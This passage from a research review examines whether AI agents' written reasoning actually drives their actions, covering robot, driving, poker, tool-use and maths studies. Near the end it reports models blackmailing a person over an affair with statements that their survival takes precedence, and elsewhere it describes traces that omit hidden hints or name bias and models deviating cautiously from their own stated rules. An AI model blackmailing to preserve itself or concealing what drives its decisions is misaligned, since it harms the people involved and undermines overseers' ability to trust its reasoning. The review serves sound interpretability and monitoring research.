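| Wrong object | Written from the wrong instruction | 11.5% |
| Wrong object | Correct | 59.3% |

Inserting a correct trace raised success from 11.5% to 59.3% even though the instruction was still wrong. The camera image was compatible with all ten tasks, so the robot could find the right goal only in the trace. Success improved on every task, by 10 to 87 points.

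But the robot was also using the instruction directly. Before the experiment, Trinh and colleagues had predicted that a correct trace would bring success to within 5 to 15 points of normal, but the gap was 38 points. Part of this gap may come from having two conflicting texts in the prompt, or from inserting the trace slightly differently from how the model normally receives it.

The robot still succeeded in 76.5% of attempts when its reasoning trace named the wrong object. Many of the substituted objects weren't in the scene, so the robot couldn't have followed those traces even if it relied on them completely. The researchers watched five attempts, and in the two that failed, the robot acted on the wrongly named object.

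The effect also depended on the task. In an earlier run, wrong object names in the trace lowered success by 19.3 points on these ten tasks but by only 3.2 to 6.2 points on three other task sets, where the scene gives more information about what to do. A trace seems to matter most when the robot can't easily get the same information elsewhere. In the file task, the history also contained all the information, but the models used it poorly unless they wrote out their reasoning.

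People can also use this dependence to help a robot. Trinh and colleagues describe an earlier robot policy, Embodied Chain-of-Thought, in which using human feedback to rewrite the reasoning trace raised success on the hardest tasks from 32% to 80%.

*Fast ECoT* (2025) speeds up that policy by reusing earlier thoughts. To test how much each part of the trace matters, the researchers stopped it after a given number of steps, forced the robot to act, and measured how far the resulting movement was from the one it would have made after the full trace. A large distance means that the later steps mattered. They call this measure "action faithfulness", but in this report's terms it measures causal dependence.

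The distance was notably low when the researchers removed the whole trace. They attribute this to the underlying model, which had learned to control robots without writing any reasoning. Such an agent may be able to choose an action before it starts writing, and the same could be true of other models that learn a reasoning format late in training.

*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) trained a robot policy with rewards for traces that match what the robot observes and whose steps fit together. In unusual test scenes, the trained policy responded to the relevant change 1.6 times as much as a leading policy did. This suggests that training can strengthen the connection between traces and actions, though the better traces may also have taught the policy to attend more to the scene.

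Actions also depended strongly on the written reasoning in a navigation study, *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026). When researchers inserted a fixed trace, the model's accuracy in choosing a direction fell to 11.84%. A plausible trace with a wrong conclusion caused a similar drop. They argue that this rules out simple copying of words such as "left" and "right". That isn't convincing if the plausible traces named the wrong direction in their conclusions, because a model that only copied that word would have failed too.

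### Driving systems

Language-based driving models also write out their reasoning before they plan a path, for example that the car should slow down because a pedestrian is entering a crossing. In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) edited this reasoning in four models.

They deleted the text, reversed its decision, or replaced the decision with one from another scene, then measured the average distance between the new path and the original. Almost any change in wording can move a path slightly, so they subtracted the effect of a paraphrase. They also blanked the cameras for comparison. Distances are in metres. DriveLM and PhysicalAI-AV are two sets of recorded driving scenes.

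| Model and scenes | Text deleted | Decision reversed | Decision from another scene | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 2.37 |
| ORION, DriveLM | 0.18 | −0.02 | 0.02 | 2.41 |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.67 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 2.58 |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.22 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 3.24 |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.01 | 0.64 | 0.48 | 3.28 |

AutoVLA and ORION changed their actions more when the written reasoning was missing than when it stated the opposite decision. ORION's planner receives a numerical summary from the language model instead of the text, which may explain why reversing the decision had no effect.

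Alpamayo-1.5 was more sensitive to the content of the text. Its path barely changed when the text was removed, but reversing the decision in the text moved the path by 0.64 metres on average. The model apparently didn't need the reasons to plan its usual path, although wrong reasons could still change that path. It has the same design as Alpamayo-R1 but was also trained with reinforcement learning, which may have increased this sensitivity.

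Most of these edits called for a different action, but on average the car did almost the same thing, probably because the cameras and the car's recent motion already provide most of what the model needs to predict a path. However, blanking the cameras is a drastic change, and even a small shift could matter when a car is passing a stopped truck.

In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) changed the question instead of the trace and found a similar gap between what models say and how they drive. They asked 13 models about causes in a scene, including what the car would have done if a light had been red. The accuracy of a model's answers didn't predict the accuracy of its paths. When the prompt described a change to the scene, such as the red light, most models either overreacted or kept nearly the same path as before.

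Manalu and colleagues also edited the images to remove an object that the model had given as its reason, such as a truck, and had the model write a new trace. The new traces never described the removed object as present, so the models' written reasons did respond to the scene. The paths didn't always change with the reasons. In one case, Alpamayo-1.5's trace changed from "nudge right" to "nudge left" while its path stayed about the same.

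The final comparison was between what the models wrote and what they did when nobody interfered. On DriveLM, AutoVLA went the way it had written in all but 15 of the 202 scenes where it named left or right. Alpamayo-1.5 did so in only 71 of 155 scenes, about as often as a coin toss would match.

AutoVLA's result shows why agreement between a trace and an action isn't evidence that the action depends on the trace. The model's text almost always matched its path, but reversing the text changed the path little. The text and the path probably both came from the same camera images and driving instructions.

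Alpamayo-1.5 shows the opposite pattern. Its path responded to edits, but its written direction didn't predict where it went. This may be partly because the researchers measured direction by whether the path ended to the left or right, while Alpamayo-1.5 often writes about small adjustments within a lane. If a car nudges left around an obstacle while the road bends right, its path will still end on the right. Comparing the path with the centre of the lane would be a fairer test.

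## Whether the stated decision follows from the stated reasons

When an agent's action doesn't fit its trace, the agent may have stated a decision that its reasons don't support, or it may have stated one decision and then done something else. The driving model that wrote one direction and went the other may have done the second. Text-based agents seem to do that rarely, at least when they have to state the decision in a fixed form. More often, they state a decision that their reasons don't support.

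### Four labelled lines in a poker game

Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, used simulated Texas Hold'em poker to measure the two steps separately. The study is a preprint by a single author. A language model plays every seat, and in the most detailed version it writes four labelled lines before it acts:

- its equity, meaning its estimated chance of winning the hand
- the pot odds, meaning the share of the pot that a call would cost
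- the rule for choosing an action
- its decision to fold, check, call or raise

If the pot holds P chips and a call costs c, the pot odds are

c / (P + c)

If an agent with equity E puts in c chips to call for a pot of P chips, it wins P with probability E and loses c otherwise. Ignoring later betting, the call gains chips on average if E · P > (1 − E) · c, which simplifies to E > c / (P + c). In a sample prompt from the study, the pot is 15 chips and the agent must put in 10 to call, so it needs to win more than 40% of the time.

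Under the prompt's rule, the agent should fold if its equity is below the pot odds, raise if its equity exceeds them by more than 0.05, and otherwise call. The agent copies this rule into the third line. Wang's program estimates the equity from 500 simulations and applies the same rule to produce a reference action. Wang can then check whether the agent's estimate matches the simulations, whether its decision follows from its own numbers, and whether its action matches its decision.

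### Reading the decision from a tag

How often an agent appears to contradict its stated decision depends heavily on how the researcher finds that decision in the text. Wang tried two programs. One read a line that began with "DECISION". The other searched the free text for phrases such as "should raise" or "best to call" and used the last match. The table shows how often the agent's action disagreed with the decision each program found.

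| Model | Guessed from free text | Read from the tag |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26.4% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 22.0% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | not measurable | 1.4% |

DeepSeek-Reasoner returns its native reasoning separately from its answer, so the phrase search found almost nothing to read.

The phrase search fails because an agent that weighs its options mentions several actions. Suppose it writes, "I should raise here, although against a more careful player it would be best to call," and then raises. The search records "call" and counts a contradiction. The search also found no usable phrase in about half of Haiku's responses.

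The two Haiku rates probably come from different prompts. Their margins of error imply about 200 decisions for the free-text rate, which fits an ordinary step-by-step prompt, and about 1,900 for the tag rate, which fits the four-line prompt. Gemini's two rates fit a single set of 441 decisions, so they are better evidence that the parser caused the difference. If they do share that set, the phrase search misread about one in five of the responses it could parse.

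Wang doesn't claim that published rates of unfaithfulness are wrong by the same factor. Experiments that edit a trace and observe the resulting action don't have to guess what the agent decided. But studies that infer the decision from ordinary prose could have a similar problem, even if they use a better method than searching for phrases.

*Say One Thing, Do Another?* (Dong, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested agents that operate phone apps. Another model read each reasoning trace and predicted the action it implied. Agents more often failed to take the correct action when the trace implied it than took the correct action when the trace was wrong. The first kind of mismatch, an execution failure, persisted even in the largest models tested.

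The model that read the traces also saw the screen, because a trace may refer to "the confirm button below", for example. It could therefore have picked the correct button itself when the trace was vague, which would make the agent's reasoning look better than it was. Dong and colleagues checked the readings against human labels and report high accuracy, but they dropped cases where the annotators disagreed. Phone agents can also name the right button and then tap the wrong place, an error that poker agents can't make.

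A tag avoids the guesswork, but close agreement between tag and action shows little about the reasoning. The tag comes just before the action, so the model only has to copy one word, much as it does after CogRouter's last field. Asking for a tag may also make agents more consistent. Responses without a tag can't be checked this way, so DeepSeek-Reasoner's 1.4% covers only the 62% of responses that included one.

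### When the decision contradicts the rule

In one hand from Wang's logs, Haiku wrote an equity of 0.42, pot odds of 0.167 and the correct rule. The rule implied a raise, because the equity was above the raising threshold of 0.217. Haiku called instead. Its stated reason was that its hand was too marginal to raise against several opponents.

Haiku did the arithmetic for the inputs, then overrode the result based on a general impression of the hand. It gave a reason, but the explanation comes after the decision line in the printed log, so it may be a rationalisation.

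Over 1,928 fully readable decisions, Haiku matched the reference action 62.1% of the time. Wang sorted 653 of its 731 errors into three groups:

| Cause | Share of errors |
|---|---|
| Equity estimate off by more than 0.15 | 37.8% |
| Plausible inputs and correct rule, but a decision that doesn't follow | 33.4% |
| Equity close to a threshold | 28.8% |

Haiku thus misapplied the rule in 218 (11.3%) of its readable decisions. In these cases, its stated equity was well above the threshold for raising, by 0.19 on average.

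In 99.5% of these cases, Haiku was too cautious, as in the example. Wang argues that a model that couldn't compare the numbers would make mistakes in both directions. But raising is the boldest action available, so any mistake is a cautious one when the rule implies a raise, which weakens the argument.

The rule also implies a raise very often. If nobody has bet, a call costs nothing and the pot odds are zero, so the agent should raise with any equity above 0.05. A fairer measure of caution would compare how often Haiku departs from the rule when the rule implies a raise and when it implies a fold, but Wang doesn't report those rates.

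A second experiment gives better evidence that the model could have followed the rule. Wang told Haiku to apply the rule mechanically, without commenting on the quality of the hand. Misapplications fell from 13.9% of decisions to 6.8%, and agreement with the reference rose from 60.6% to 68.8%. But the prompt also told Haiku that it "MUST raise" above the threshold, even with a weak-looking hand, so some of the improvement may come from a general push towards raising. A prompt that told Haiku to follow the rule without naming any action would separate the two effects.

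DeepSeek-Reasoner made this mistake much less often. Misapplying the rule accounted for 8.4% of its 466 interpretable errors and 3.1% of its readable decisions. About half of its errors came from poor equity estimates, and about four-fifths of the estimates that were far off were too low. DeepSeek may therefore also lean towards caution, but because of its estimates rather than how it applies the rule.

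Another possible explanation is that DeepSeek decides to call in its native reasoning, before it writes the four lines, and then writes an equity that makes the call look correct. The lines would then be consistent without showing how the model decided. Comparing the equity in the answer with any earlier estimate in the native reasoning would help test this guess.

### What the reference rule can and cannot show

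The reference rule uses only equity and pot odds, whereas a good player also thinks about later betting and what can be inferred from an opponent's bet. Some of Haiku's cautious decisions may therefore have been better poker than the raises the rule prescribed.

Wang points out that the contradiction in each hand doesn't depend on the reference being right. Haiku wrote a rule and two numbers, and its decision didn't follow from them, so someone who used those three lines to predict the decision would have been wrong.

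The totals depend on the reference action, though, because Wang looked for misapplications only among decisions that differed from it. If Haiku broke its stated rule but still chose the reference action, the decision isn't among the 218, so Haiku may have broken the rule more often than 11.3% of the time. The check also covers only what the agent wrote, so it can't detect an influence that the trace leaves out.

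Wang also tested a prompt that included a rule but asked for no written reasoning, and it didn't reliably help. Haiku matched the reference in 54.6% of decisions with this prompt, compared with 61.0% when it reasoned step by step, and Gemini did worse with it than with any other prompt. Wang suggests that Haiku has difficulty applying the rule even when the prompt supplies it.

But the prompt told the agent to "call or raise" when its equity exceeded the pot odds, while the reference required a raise once the margin passed 0.05. An agent could follow its instructions by calling with a strong hand, and Wang would still count the decision as wrong. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether agents apply rules they know.

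### Correct calculations and the wrong button

Researchers use the term "knowing-doing gap" for cases where a model can work out what to do but does something else. Dai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?*, give an example in which Qwen2.5-3B reasons that folding a weak hand is optimal and then raises. Wang rarely saw models fail to carry out a stated conclusion in this way. Dai and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini rate 20 traces per model from 0 to 2 on how well the actions matched the reasoning. Qwen2.5-3B had the lowest average score, 1.53, and the highest was 1.88. Very small models may therefore fail to act on their conclusions more often, but the rating doesn't show which step went wrong.

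A much larger gap appears in *LLMs are Greedy Agents* by Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025). Their agent repeatedly chooses among coloured buttons with unknown average rewards. To do well, it has to balance pressing the best button so far against trying others. The researchers asked Gemma2 27B to use a standard algorithm called UCB (upper confidence bound), which gives each button the score

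average reward + √(2 ln t / n)

where t is the total number of presses so far and n is the number for that button. A button that the agent has never pressed gets an infinite score, so the algorithm tries every button before repeating one.

Gemma2 gave the highest score to the correct button in 87% of its traces. In those traces, it pressed that button only 21% of the time, and 58% of the time it pressed the best button among those it had already tried. The paper elsewhere gives 89% instead of 87% and 64% instead of 58%, but with either set of figures, Gemma2 calculated the correct button much more often than it acted on the calculation.

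One printed response shows that an agent's choice can contradict its own calculations. The agent has pressed only blue and green. It calculates scores of about 1.17 for blue and 1.47 for green, and gives the untried buttons a score of infinity. It then writes that green has the highest score, presses green, and says that it will explore the others later.

In this example, Gemma2's action follows its stated decision, but the decision contradicts the scores, which is the same kind of mistake Haiku made. Schmied and colleagues compared the scores with the final action, so their percentages combine two steps, from scores to decision and from decision to action. Wang's low rate of disagreement between decision and action is therefore compatible with their result.

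Other differences could explain why Gemma2's gap is so much larger. It is an older model, and it can repeat the mistake on every turn while a button remains untried. When the researchers had the agent try every button once at the start, Gemma2 27B came close to the algorithm's performance. This suggests that it mainly had trouble choosing untried buttons and could act sensibly on ordinary averages.

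Fine-tuning on the UCB algorithm's choices reduced agents' need to write out the calculation. They performed about as well as the algorithm whether or not their training examples included written calculations.

Native reasoning may also narrow the gap. *From Knowing to Acting* (2026) tested models on tasks that all require an external tool. It measured how often a model judged the need for a tool correctly but acted wrongly, then subtracted how often it judged wrongly but acted correctly. The difference was 42.58 percentage points for the standard version of Qwen3-235B and 1.96 for the thinking version. The two versions also differ in training, so reasoning may not account for all of the improvement.

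In the maze experiments described earlier, Okcu and colleagues found three cases where the agent walked into a wall even though it correctly answered a separate question about whether that direction was blocked. They also estimated how much worse the agent's action was than the best action given what it seemed to believe:

R = max_b E[g(s_b)] − E[g(s_a)]

Here a is the action taken, s_a is the state it leads to, and the maximum is over all possible actions b. The function g gives the value the agent seems to place on a state, and E averages over the agent's estimated beliefs about its current state. R averaged 0.467 when the agent had to act immediately and 0.268 after it had reasoned.

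The researchers inferred the model's beliefs and values from its activations, using its own choices to fit the values. Before reasoning, the fitted values predicted only 29.2% of actions in new states, compared with 25% for guessing among four directions. After reasoning, they predicted 45.2%. Part of the fall in R could therefore come from a better estimate of the model's values.

### Auditing the reasons before acting

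*Computation, Not Memory* showed, by swapping traces, that an agent often acts on bad reasoning, so catching a bad step before the agent acts could prevent a bad action. With Wang's labelled lines, a simple script in the harness could compare 0.42 with 0.217, find that "call" doesn't follow, and prompt the agent to reconsider. But code that can apply the rule could also choose the action. Most traces contain ordinary sentences, and checking those takes another model or another pass by the same one.

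In *Verify Before You Commit*, Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026) propose a method of this kind called SAVER (Self-Audited Verified Reasoning). The model writes four candidate traces under different instructions, such as starting from the evidence or from assumptions. SAVER selects two that differ in structure and audits each for six kinds of fault, including contradictions, missing assumptions and circular reasoning. The model rewrites only the faulty steps, and the audit repeats for up to ten rounds before the agent commits to an answer.

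In one case, the question was how many seats an arena has. In a candidate trace, the model estimated 3,500 to 4,000 from similar arenas and settled on 3,700. The audit flagged this as an unjustified inference, and the repair replaced the guess with a figure from a retrieved source.

The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts.

| Method | Exactly correct answers | Traces with no detected fault |
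|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning | 38.3% | 24.9% |
| Debate among agents | 43.1% | 36.7% |
| SAVER without auditing | 43.8% | 42.7% |
| SAVER without repair | 44.0% | 33.7% |
| Full SAVER | 43.7% | 81.4% |

Repair more than doubled the share of traces with no detected fault but barely changed accuracy. Perhaps most of the faults didn't affect the answers, or perhaps the model would have reached the same answers whatever the intermediate steps contained.

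The improvement in the traces is also hard to interpret, because Yuan and colleagues scored every method with the auditing procedure that SAVER uses to revise its traces. SAVER keeps revising until that procedure finds no faults or the rounds run out, so a high score shows that it can remove the faults the procedure detects. Independent human ratings would be a better test of whether the reasoning improved.

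All six of their benchmarks involve answering questions or checking claims, with no environment that the agent can damage. Auditing might be more useful in the file task, where one faulty step can lead to a forbidden move, but the agent would have to write and check several traces at every turn. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge the extra work and say that SAVER can't yet adjust the amount of checking to the difficulty of the task.

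*Faithful-First Reasoning, Planning, and Acting for Multimodal LLMs* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) presents FaithAct, a method for checking reasoning about images. FaithAct lists the objects mentioned in each reasoning step, uses two vision models to estimate whether they are in the picture, and has the model revise steps with too little support. With Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the average score for visual support rose from 48.2% to 58.9%. As with SAVER, the same measure guides the revisions and produces the score. On questions about real-world photographs, accuracy rose from 70.1% to 74.5% for Qwen but changed by less than half a percentage point for the other two models.

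Both papers describe their methods as improving faithfulness, but they only check whether the evidence supports the reasoning. A model could describe every object in a picture correctly and still choose its answer for some other reason. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they don't measure whether the written reasoning matches how the model actually reaches its decision.

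## Whether the written reasoning gives the model's actual reasons

An agent can give reasons that fit the evidence and act on a decision that follows from them, yet leave out what led it to those reasons, as in the earlier example of the mug and the coffee machine. Checking the written reasoning against the facts might not reveal the omission, because the sentence about where mugs usually are could well be true.

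Experiments show that models' written reasoning leaves out some things that influence their answers. Models also often seem to have an answer before they write anything when they can answer the question without reasoning. The written reasoning contributes more to the answer on harder problems. None of these experiments used CogRouter's four levels, so applying the findings to its traces is partly guesswork.

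### What a required field shows

CogRouter's format has a Reflection field at Levels 3 and 4, which the model must fill in whether or not looking back affects its choice. This is clearest at the first step of a task, where the agent that Yang and colleagues trained sometimes uses Level 4. The agent hasn't done anything yet, but it still has to write how effective its recent actions were and what it learned.

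Let R mean that reflection affected the action, and F that the trace has a Reflection field. By Bayes' rule:

P(R | F) / P(not R | F) = [P(F | R) / P(F | not R)] × [P(R) / P(not R)]

At Level 4, the model fills in the field either way, so the first ratio on the right is about 1. Someone who sees the field therefore knows no more than someone who sees only the level number.

The level number carries some information because the agent chooses it. If the agent mostly picks Level 3 after a surprise, the surprise probably affects how much it writes. But the agent might have taken the same action at Level 1.

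The contents of a field can be better evidence, since the model could have written something else. Suppose the Evaluation field rates the greenhouse above the living room, and the agent goes to the greenhouse. The comparison may have determined the choice, or the agent may have already favoured the greenhouse and rated it accordingly. A researcher could swap the two ratings and let the model write the final Reasoning field itself. If the agent still chose the greenhouse, the comparison probably didn't matter at that step. If it switched, the comparison can affect the choice, though the original ratings might still have come from an earlier preference.

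### Learning from explanations of past actions

What follows is an inference from how Yang and colleagues trained CogRouter. Their experiments measure success, token use and the mix of thinking levels, but not faithfulness.

GPT-4o's fine-tuning traces are rationalisations, written to justify a given action even when it was useless. The training example in which the agent opens a door that is already open was at Level 1, so GPT-4o didn't have to explain it. At Level 4, it would have had to assess the candidate actions and conclude that opening the door was best. It might have written that this gives access to the kitchen. A model trained on such examples learns to give sensible-sounding reasons for useless actions.

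Reinforcement learning probably adds to the problem. As Yang and colleagues describe it, the four regenerated traces for each successful step don't include the one the agent wrote before acting. The process keeps the agent's own traces only for failed attempts, which training discourages. The agent would then learn to imitate explanations written after the action and to avoid some of the reasoning it really used.

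The confidence score doesn't correct this, because a trace can score well just by naming the action. Suppose the agent went to the greenhouse for no particular reason. An accurate trace might be "I have no strong preference, so I will go to the greenhouse", and a less accurate one might be "Greenhouses usually contain thermometers, so I will go to the greenhouse." Both make the action almost certain. Yang and colleagues interpret a high score as strong alignment between the thinking and the action, but a good rationalisation is also strongly aligned with the action.

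However, the trained agent writes its trace before the action, so it may well work out what to do as it fills in the fields. Similarly, a student who learns geometry from proofs by people who already knew the theorem can still use what she learned to prove something new. *Computation, Not Memory* also shows, by swapping traces, that written reasoning can steer an action even when the reasoning comes from a different history.

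The reply is weaker if the agent chooses an action before it fills in the first field. The agent is then in the same position as GPT-4o was when it wrote the training examples, and it has learned to write reasons that lead to an action that has already been chosen.

### Having an answer before writing

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) added mistakes to models' written reasoning or paraphrased it, then checked whether the answer changed. Models relied heavily on the reasoning for some tasks and mostly ignored it for others. Larger, more capable models produced less faithful reasoning on most of the tasks, possibly because they can answer more questions without it.

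In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) gave five small models yes-or-no questions and recorded each model's activations just before it started to reason. They then used a probe, a simple formula applied to those activations, to predict the model's final answer. The probe score in the table is the chance that the probe ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The accuracy columns show the percentage of correct answers without and with written reasoning.

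| Task | Gemma 2 9B accuracy | Probe | Qwen 2.5 7B accuracy | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 87.4 → 87.8 | 0.999 | 75.2 → 87.0 | 1.000 |
| Judging social behaviour | 89.8 → 88.6 | 0.996 | 87.0 → 86.4 | 0.998 |
| Plausible sports statements | 77.8 → 89.0 | 0.956 | 79.6 → 87.0 | 0.961 |
| Logical deduction | 65.4 → 89.6 | 0.878 | 78.4 → 88.6 | 0.778 |

The probe did worst on logical deduction, where reasoning raised Gemma's score by 24 points. This fits the idea that the model works out those answers as it writes. But reasoning also raised Qwen's score by 12 points on anachronisms, where the probe predicted its final answers perfectly. So writing out reasoning can apparently help a model answer correctly even when its final answer can already be predicted from its activations.

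A model can reach an answer early and still change it if its reasoning trace contains a mistake. When Cox and colleagues replaced the trace with an ellipsis, the answer changed in at most 20% of cases for 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. The models didn't need a trace for questions about anachronisms, but all five changed more than half of their answers to those questions when the researchers substituted a trace with a mistake that implied the opposite answer.

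Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, studied the decision whether to call a tool, which is closer to the choices an agent makes. They tested two open models with native reasoning, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, on two sets of questions. A probe that predicted the decision before the first word of reasoning scored above 0.9 for both models on both sets. Its early prediction matched its prediction at the end of the reasoning more than 80% of the time, so the reasoning may still change some decisions.

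Even if a probe accurately predicts whether the model will call a tool, the model may not have decided yet. In one test question, the user asks to hear the song "Baby Shark", and the only available tool sets the volume. A person could guess from the prompt that a sensible model won't call the tool. The probe may likewise be detecting that the tool doesn't fit the request.

Esakkiraja and colleagues therefore also changed the activations directly. They took the average activation before a tool call, subtracted the average before a decision not to call one, and used the difference v to steer the model:

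h′ = h + αv

Here h is the original activation and α sets the strength and direction of the push. At the strongest settings, the push reversed between 11% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model, the questions and the direction. Pushing along an unrelated direction reversed none. Qwen normally replied that it couldn't play "Baby Shark". After the push, it reasoned that the user must want to play the song by setting the volume, and set it to 100. A reader would notice the poor argument but couldn't tell from the trace that the model had been pushed.

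Cox and colleagues saw similar behaviour. When they steered a model towards calling a statement about Lionel Messi plausible, it wrote that he is a basketball player. In other cases, including some of the poker hands, the premises were true but the answer didn't follow from them. However, steering rarely changed the answers of another model they tested, which had native reasoning.

In both studies, the steering continued while the model wrote its reasoning, so the results don't show that the model's state before the first word determined its decision. There is a hint in the tool study that writing the reasoning affected the decision. On one set of questions, the strongest steering towards calling a tool changed 62% of Qwen's decisions with thinking on and 29% with thinking off. The other three comparisons also showed more changes with thinking on. If the reasoning only described a decision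 already made, one would expect the rates to be closer, although a longer response also gives the steering more time to work.

*LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) uses a probe to predict whether a task needs a tool, not whether the model will call one. The method then begins the model's response with a sentence saying that it does or doesn't need a tool. That sentence would be unnecessary if the model always acted on the early signal the probe detects.

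Some decisions seem to become fixed partway through the trace, as in the maze experiments. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) describes work by Scalena and colleagues, who found a sharp boundary in reasoning traces after which further steps no longer affect the answer.

### Influences the model doesn't mention

Even a model that reaches its answer while writing its reasoning may leave out something that affected the answer. To test for this, researchers add a hint to a question, such as "A Stanford Professor thinks the answer is D". If the hint makes the model switch to D and the written reasoning doesn't mention the professor, the reasoning is unfaithful in at least that respect.

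According to Esakkiraja and colleagues, Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that models can rely on hidden cues and give explanations that omit them. In *Thought Branches* (2025), Macar, Bogdan and colleagues cite 2025 work by Chen and colleagues as further evidence of such omissions.

Models with native reasoning may be better at reporting what influenced them. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, tested three such models, and all three described the cues that influenced them much more reliably than models without native reasoning, including GPT-4o. The cues were artificial, and the test covers only this one aspect of faithfulness. It is also unclear whether the advantage would carry over to CogRouter, which is built on models without native reasoning. CogRouter's format has no field for influences other than the merits of the action.

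Macar and colleagues examined how a hint in the prompt influences a model's answer when the reasoning doesn't mention it. They gave a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model each multiple-choice question 100 times with a hint towards a wrong answer and 100 times without. They found 40 questions where the hint made that answer at least 10 percentage points more likely, and for each picked one reasoning trace in which the model gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. Then they removed the hint from the prompt, gave the model the first few sentences of the trace, and let it finish the reasoning 100 times. They repeated this with more and more of the trace.

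The more of the trace the model received, the more often it gave the hinted answer, even though it could no longer see the hint. The increase was usually gradual, with no single sentence responsible. The model had also written "Wait", which often signals reconsideration, 30% less when it had a hint. Macar and colleagues call this "nudged reasoning".

Part of that increase would occur with any trace that ends in the hinted answer. The gradual shift is more informative because it suggests that the hint affects many small choices about what to recall and when to reconsider. As in the coffee machine example, the trace influences the answer but omits what shaped it. The researchers selected traces that didn't mention the hint, so the experiment can't show how common such traces are.

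They found something similar when Qwen3-8B decided whether to interview a job candidate. The CV stayed the same, but the name varied to suggest a Black or white man or woman. Certain arguments reliably changed the decision. For example, calling the candidate overqualified made an interview less likely, and mentioning that the candidate was bilingual often did too. The name affected how often the model used such arguments. A trace that rejects someone as overqualified may therefore state a reason that did affect the decision, but the bias is visible only when many traces for different names are compared.

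### Which sentences change the outcome

A researcher who deletes a sentence from a trace may find that the model simply writes it again later. Resampling deals with this by letting the model continue many times from the same point. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, measured the importance of a sentence S by comparing the answers after S with those after a sentence that meant something different:

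importance(S) = D_KL[p(answer | different sentence) ‖ p(answer | S)]

D_KL measures how far apart two probability distributions are and is zero if they are the same. A sentence scores close to zero if the model could replace it without affecting its answers.

When Bogdan and colleagues forced the model to answer immediately after each sentence, calculations appeared to matter most. When they let it continue reasoning, sentences that made a plan or expressed doubt mattered more. In one problem, the model has to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first reasons that each of the five digits becomes four binary digits, which gives 20. The correct answer is 19, because the first 6 is 110 in binary and a leading zero doesn't count. A sentence that leads the model to question the 20 could change the answer more than the arithmetic that follows.

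These results show that written reasoning can determine an answer, but the conditions made this effect easier to find. The main experiments used ten maths problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and the researchers ignored sentences written after the answer had become fixed. Written reasoning may matter less when an agent has little to decide, such as when it only has to walk through an open door.

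Macar and colleagues used resampling to test a stated motive. In their scenario, a model can blackmail someone by threatening to reveal his affair. They took 20 traces that led to blackmail from each of four models. Some contained statements such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", which seem to explain the blackmail.

Removing those statements made almost no difference. The researchers resampled until the idea did not reappear anywhere in the trace, which took one to four attempts on average. The importance score was about 0.001 to 0.003. For a choice between two options near 50%, that score corresponds to a shift of roughly two to four percentage points. Sentences that planned the blackmail had a larger effect.

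Macar and colleagues conclude that the statements about survival work more like rationalisations than causes. Their evidence is good for the role of the sentences but weaker for the motive, because a tendency towards self-preservation could shape the plan without the model writing it down, and deleting a sentence wouldn't remove the tendency.

They also compared two ways of adding a sentence that might discourage blackmail, such as one expressing doubt. Sentences that they wrote themselves or copied from other traces barely changed how often the model chose blackmail. Sentences with similar meanings that the model itself had produced at that point had much larger effects, sometimes eliminating blackmail. The model often ignored or soon overrode the sentences that didn't fit.

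This fits the earlier concern that the maze and file experiments overstate the effect of inserted text because the model had to act immediately. When the model can keep writing, experiments that insert sentences may instead understate the importance of its own reasoning.

### Tasks that need written computation

For some tasks, a model can't work out the answer in advance because it can do only so much computation before it writes the next token. Within a single pass through a transformer, the design behind most language models, information moves through a fixed series of layers. To feed a result from the last layer back into the first, the model has to write a token. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, measure the longest chain of operations that a model can complete without passing through readable text. For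 a standard transformer, this depth grows as

L · (log T + log D)

where L is the number of layers, T the number of tokens and D the size of the activation vectors. If a model instead fed its hidden activations back into itself for N rounds without writing words, the depth would be roughly N times as large.

By one calculation, Gemma 3 27B can perform at most 11,662 sequential operations without writing text. If a problem needs a longer chain, part of the solution has to pass through the written text. Under widely believed assumptions, some planning problems can't be solved by shallow computations.

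We can't tell from this limit which agent tasks exceed it. Most of the operations are simple, such as additions and multiplications, and 11,662 is an upper bound, so a model may do much less in practice. A single pass is probably enough to choose between the greenhouse and the living room, but it might not be enough to plan a long ScienceWorld task.

*When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) provides some experimental support. It measures depth by the number of equations in a maths problem. Without written reasoning, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 45.5% of the problems with one equation and 15.4% of those with seven or more. With written reasoning, it solved 82% to 88% at every depth. However, written reasoning improved the score by more than 35 points even on problems with one equation, so the benefit can't come only from depth as measured here. Problems with more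 equations may also be harder in other ways.

Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, propose a version of the measure that developers can calculate before training a model. They quote OpenAI's chief scientist as saying that the depth of the company's frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. If that is right, these models still have to write out any sufficiently long chain of reasoning.

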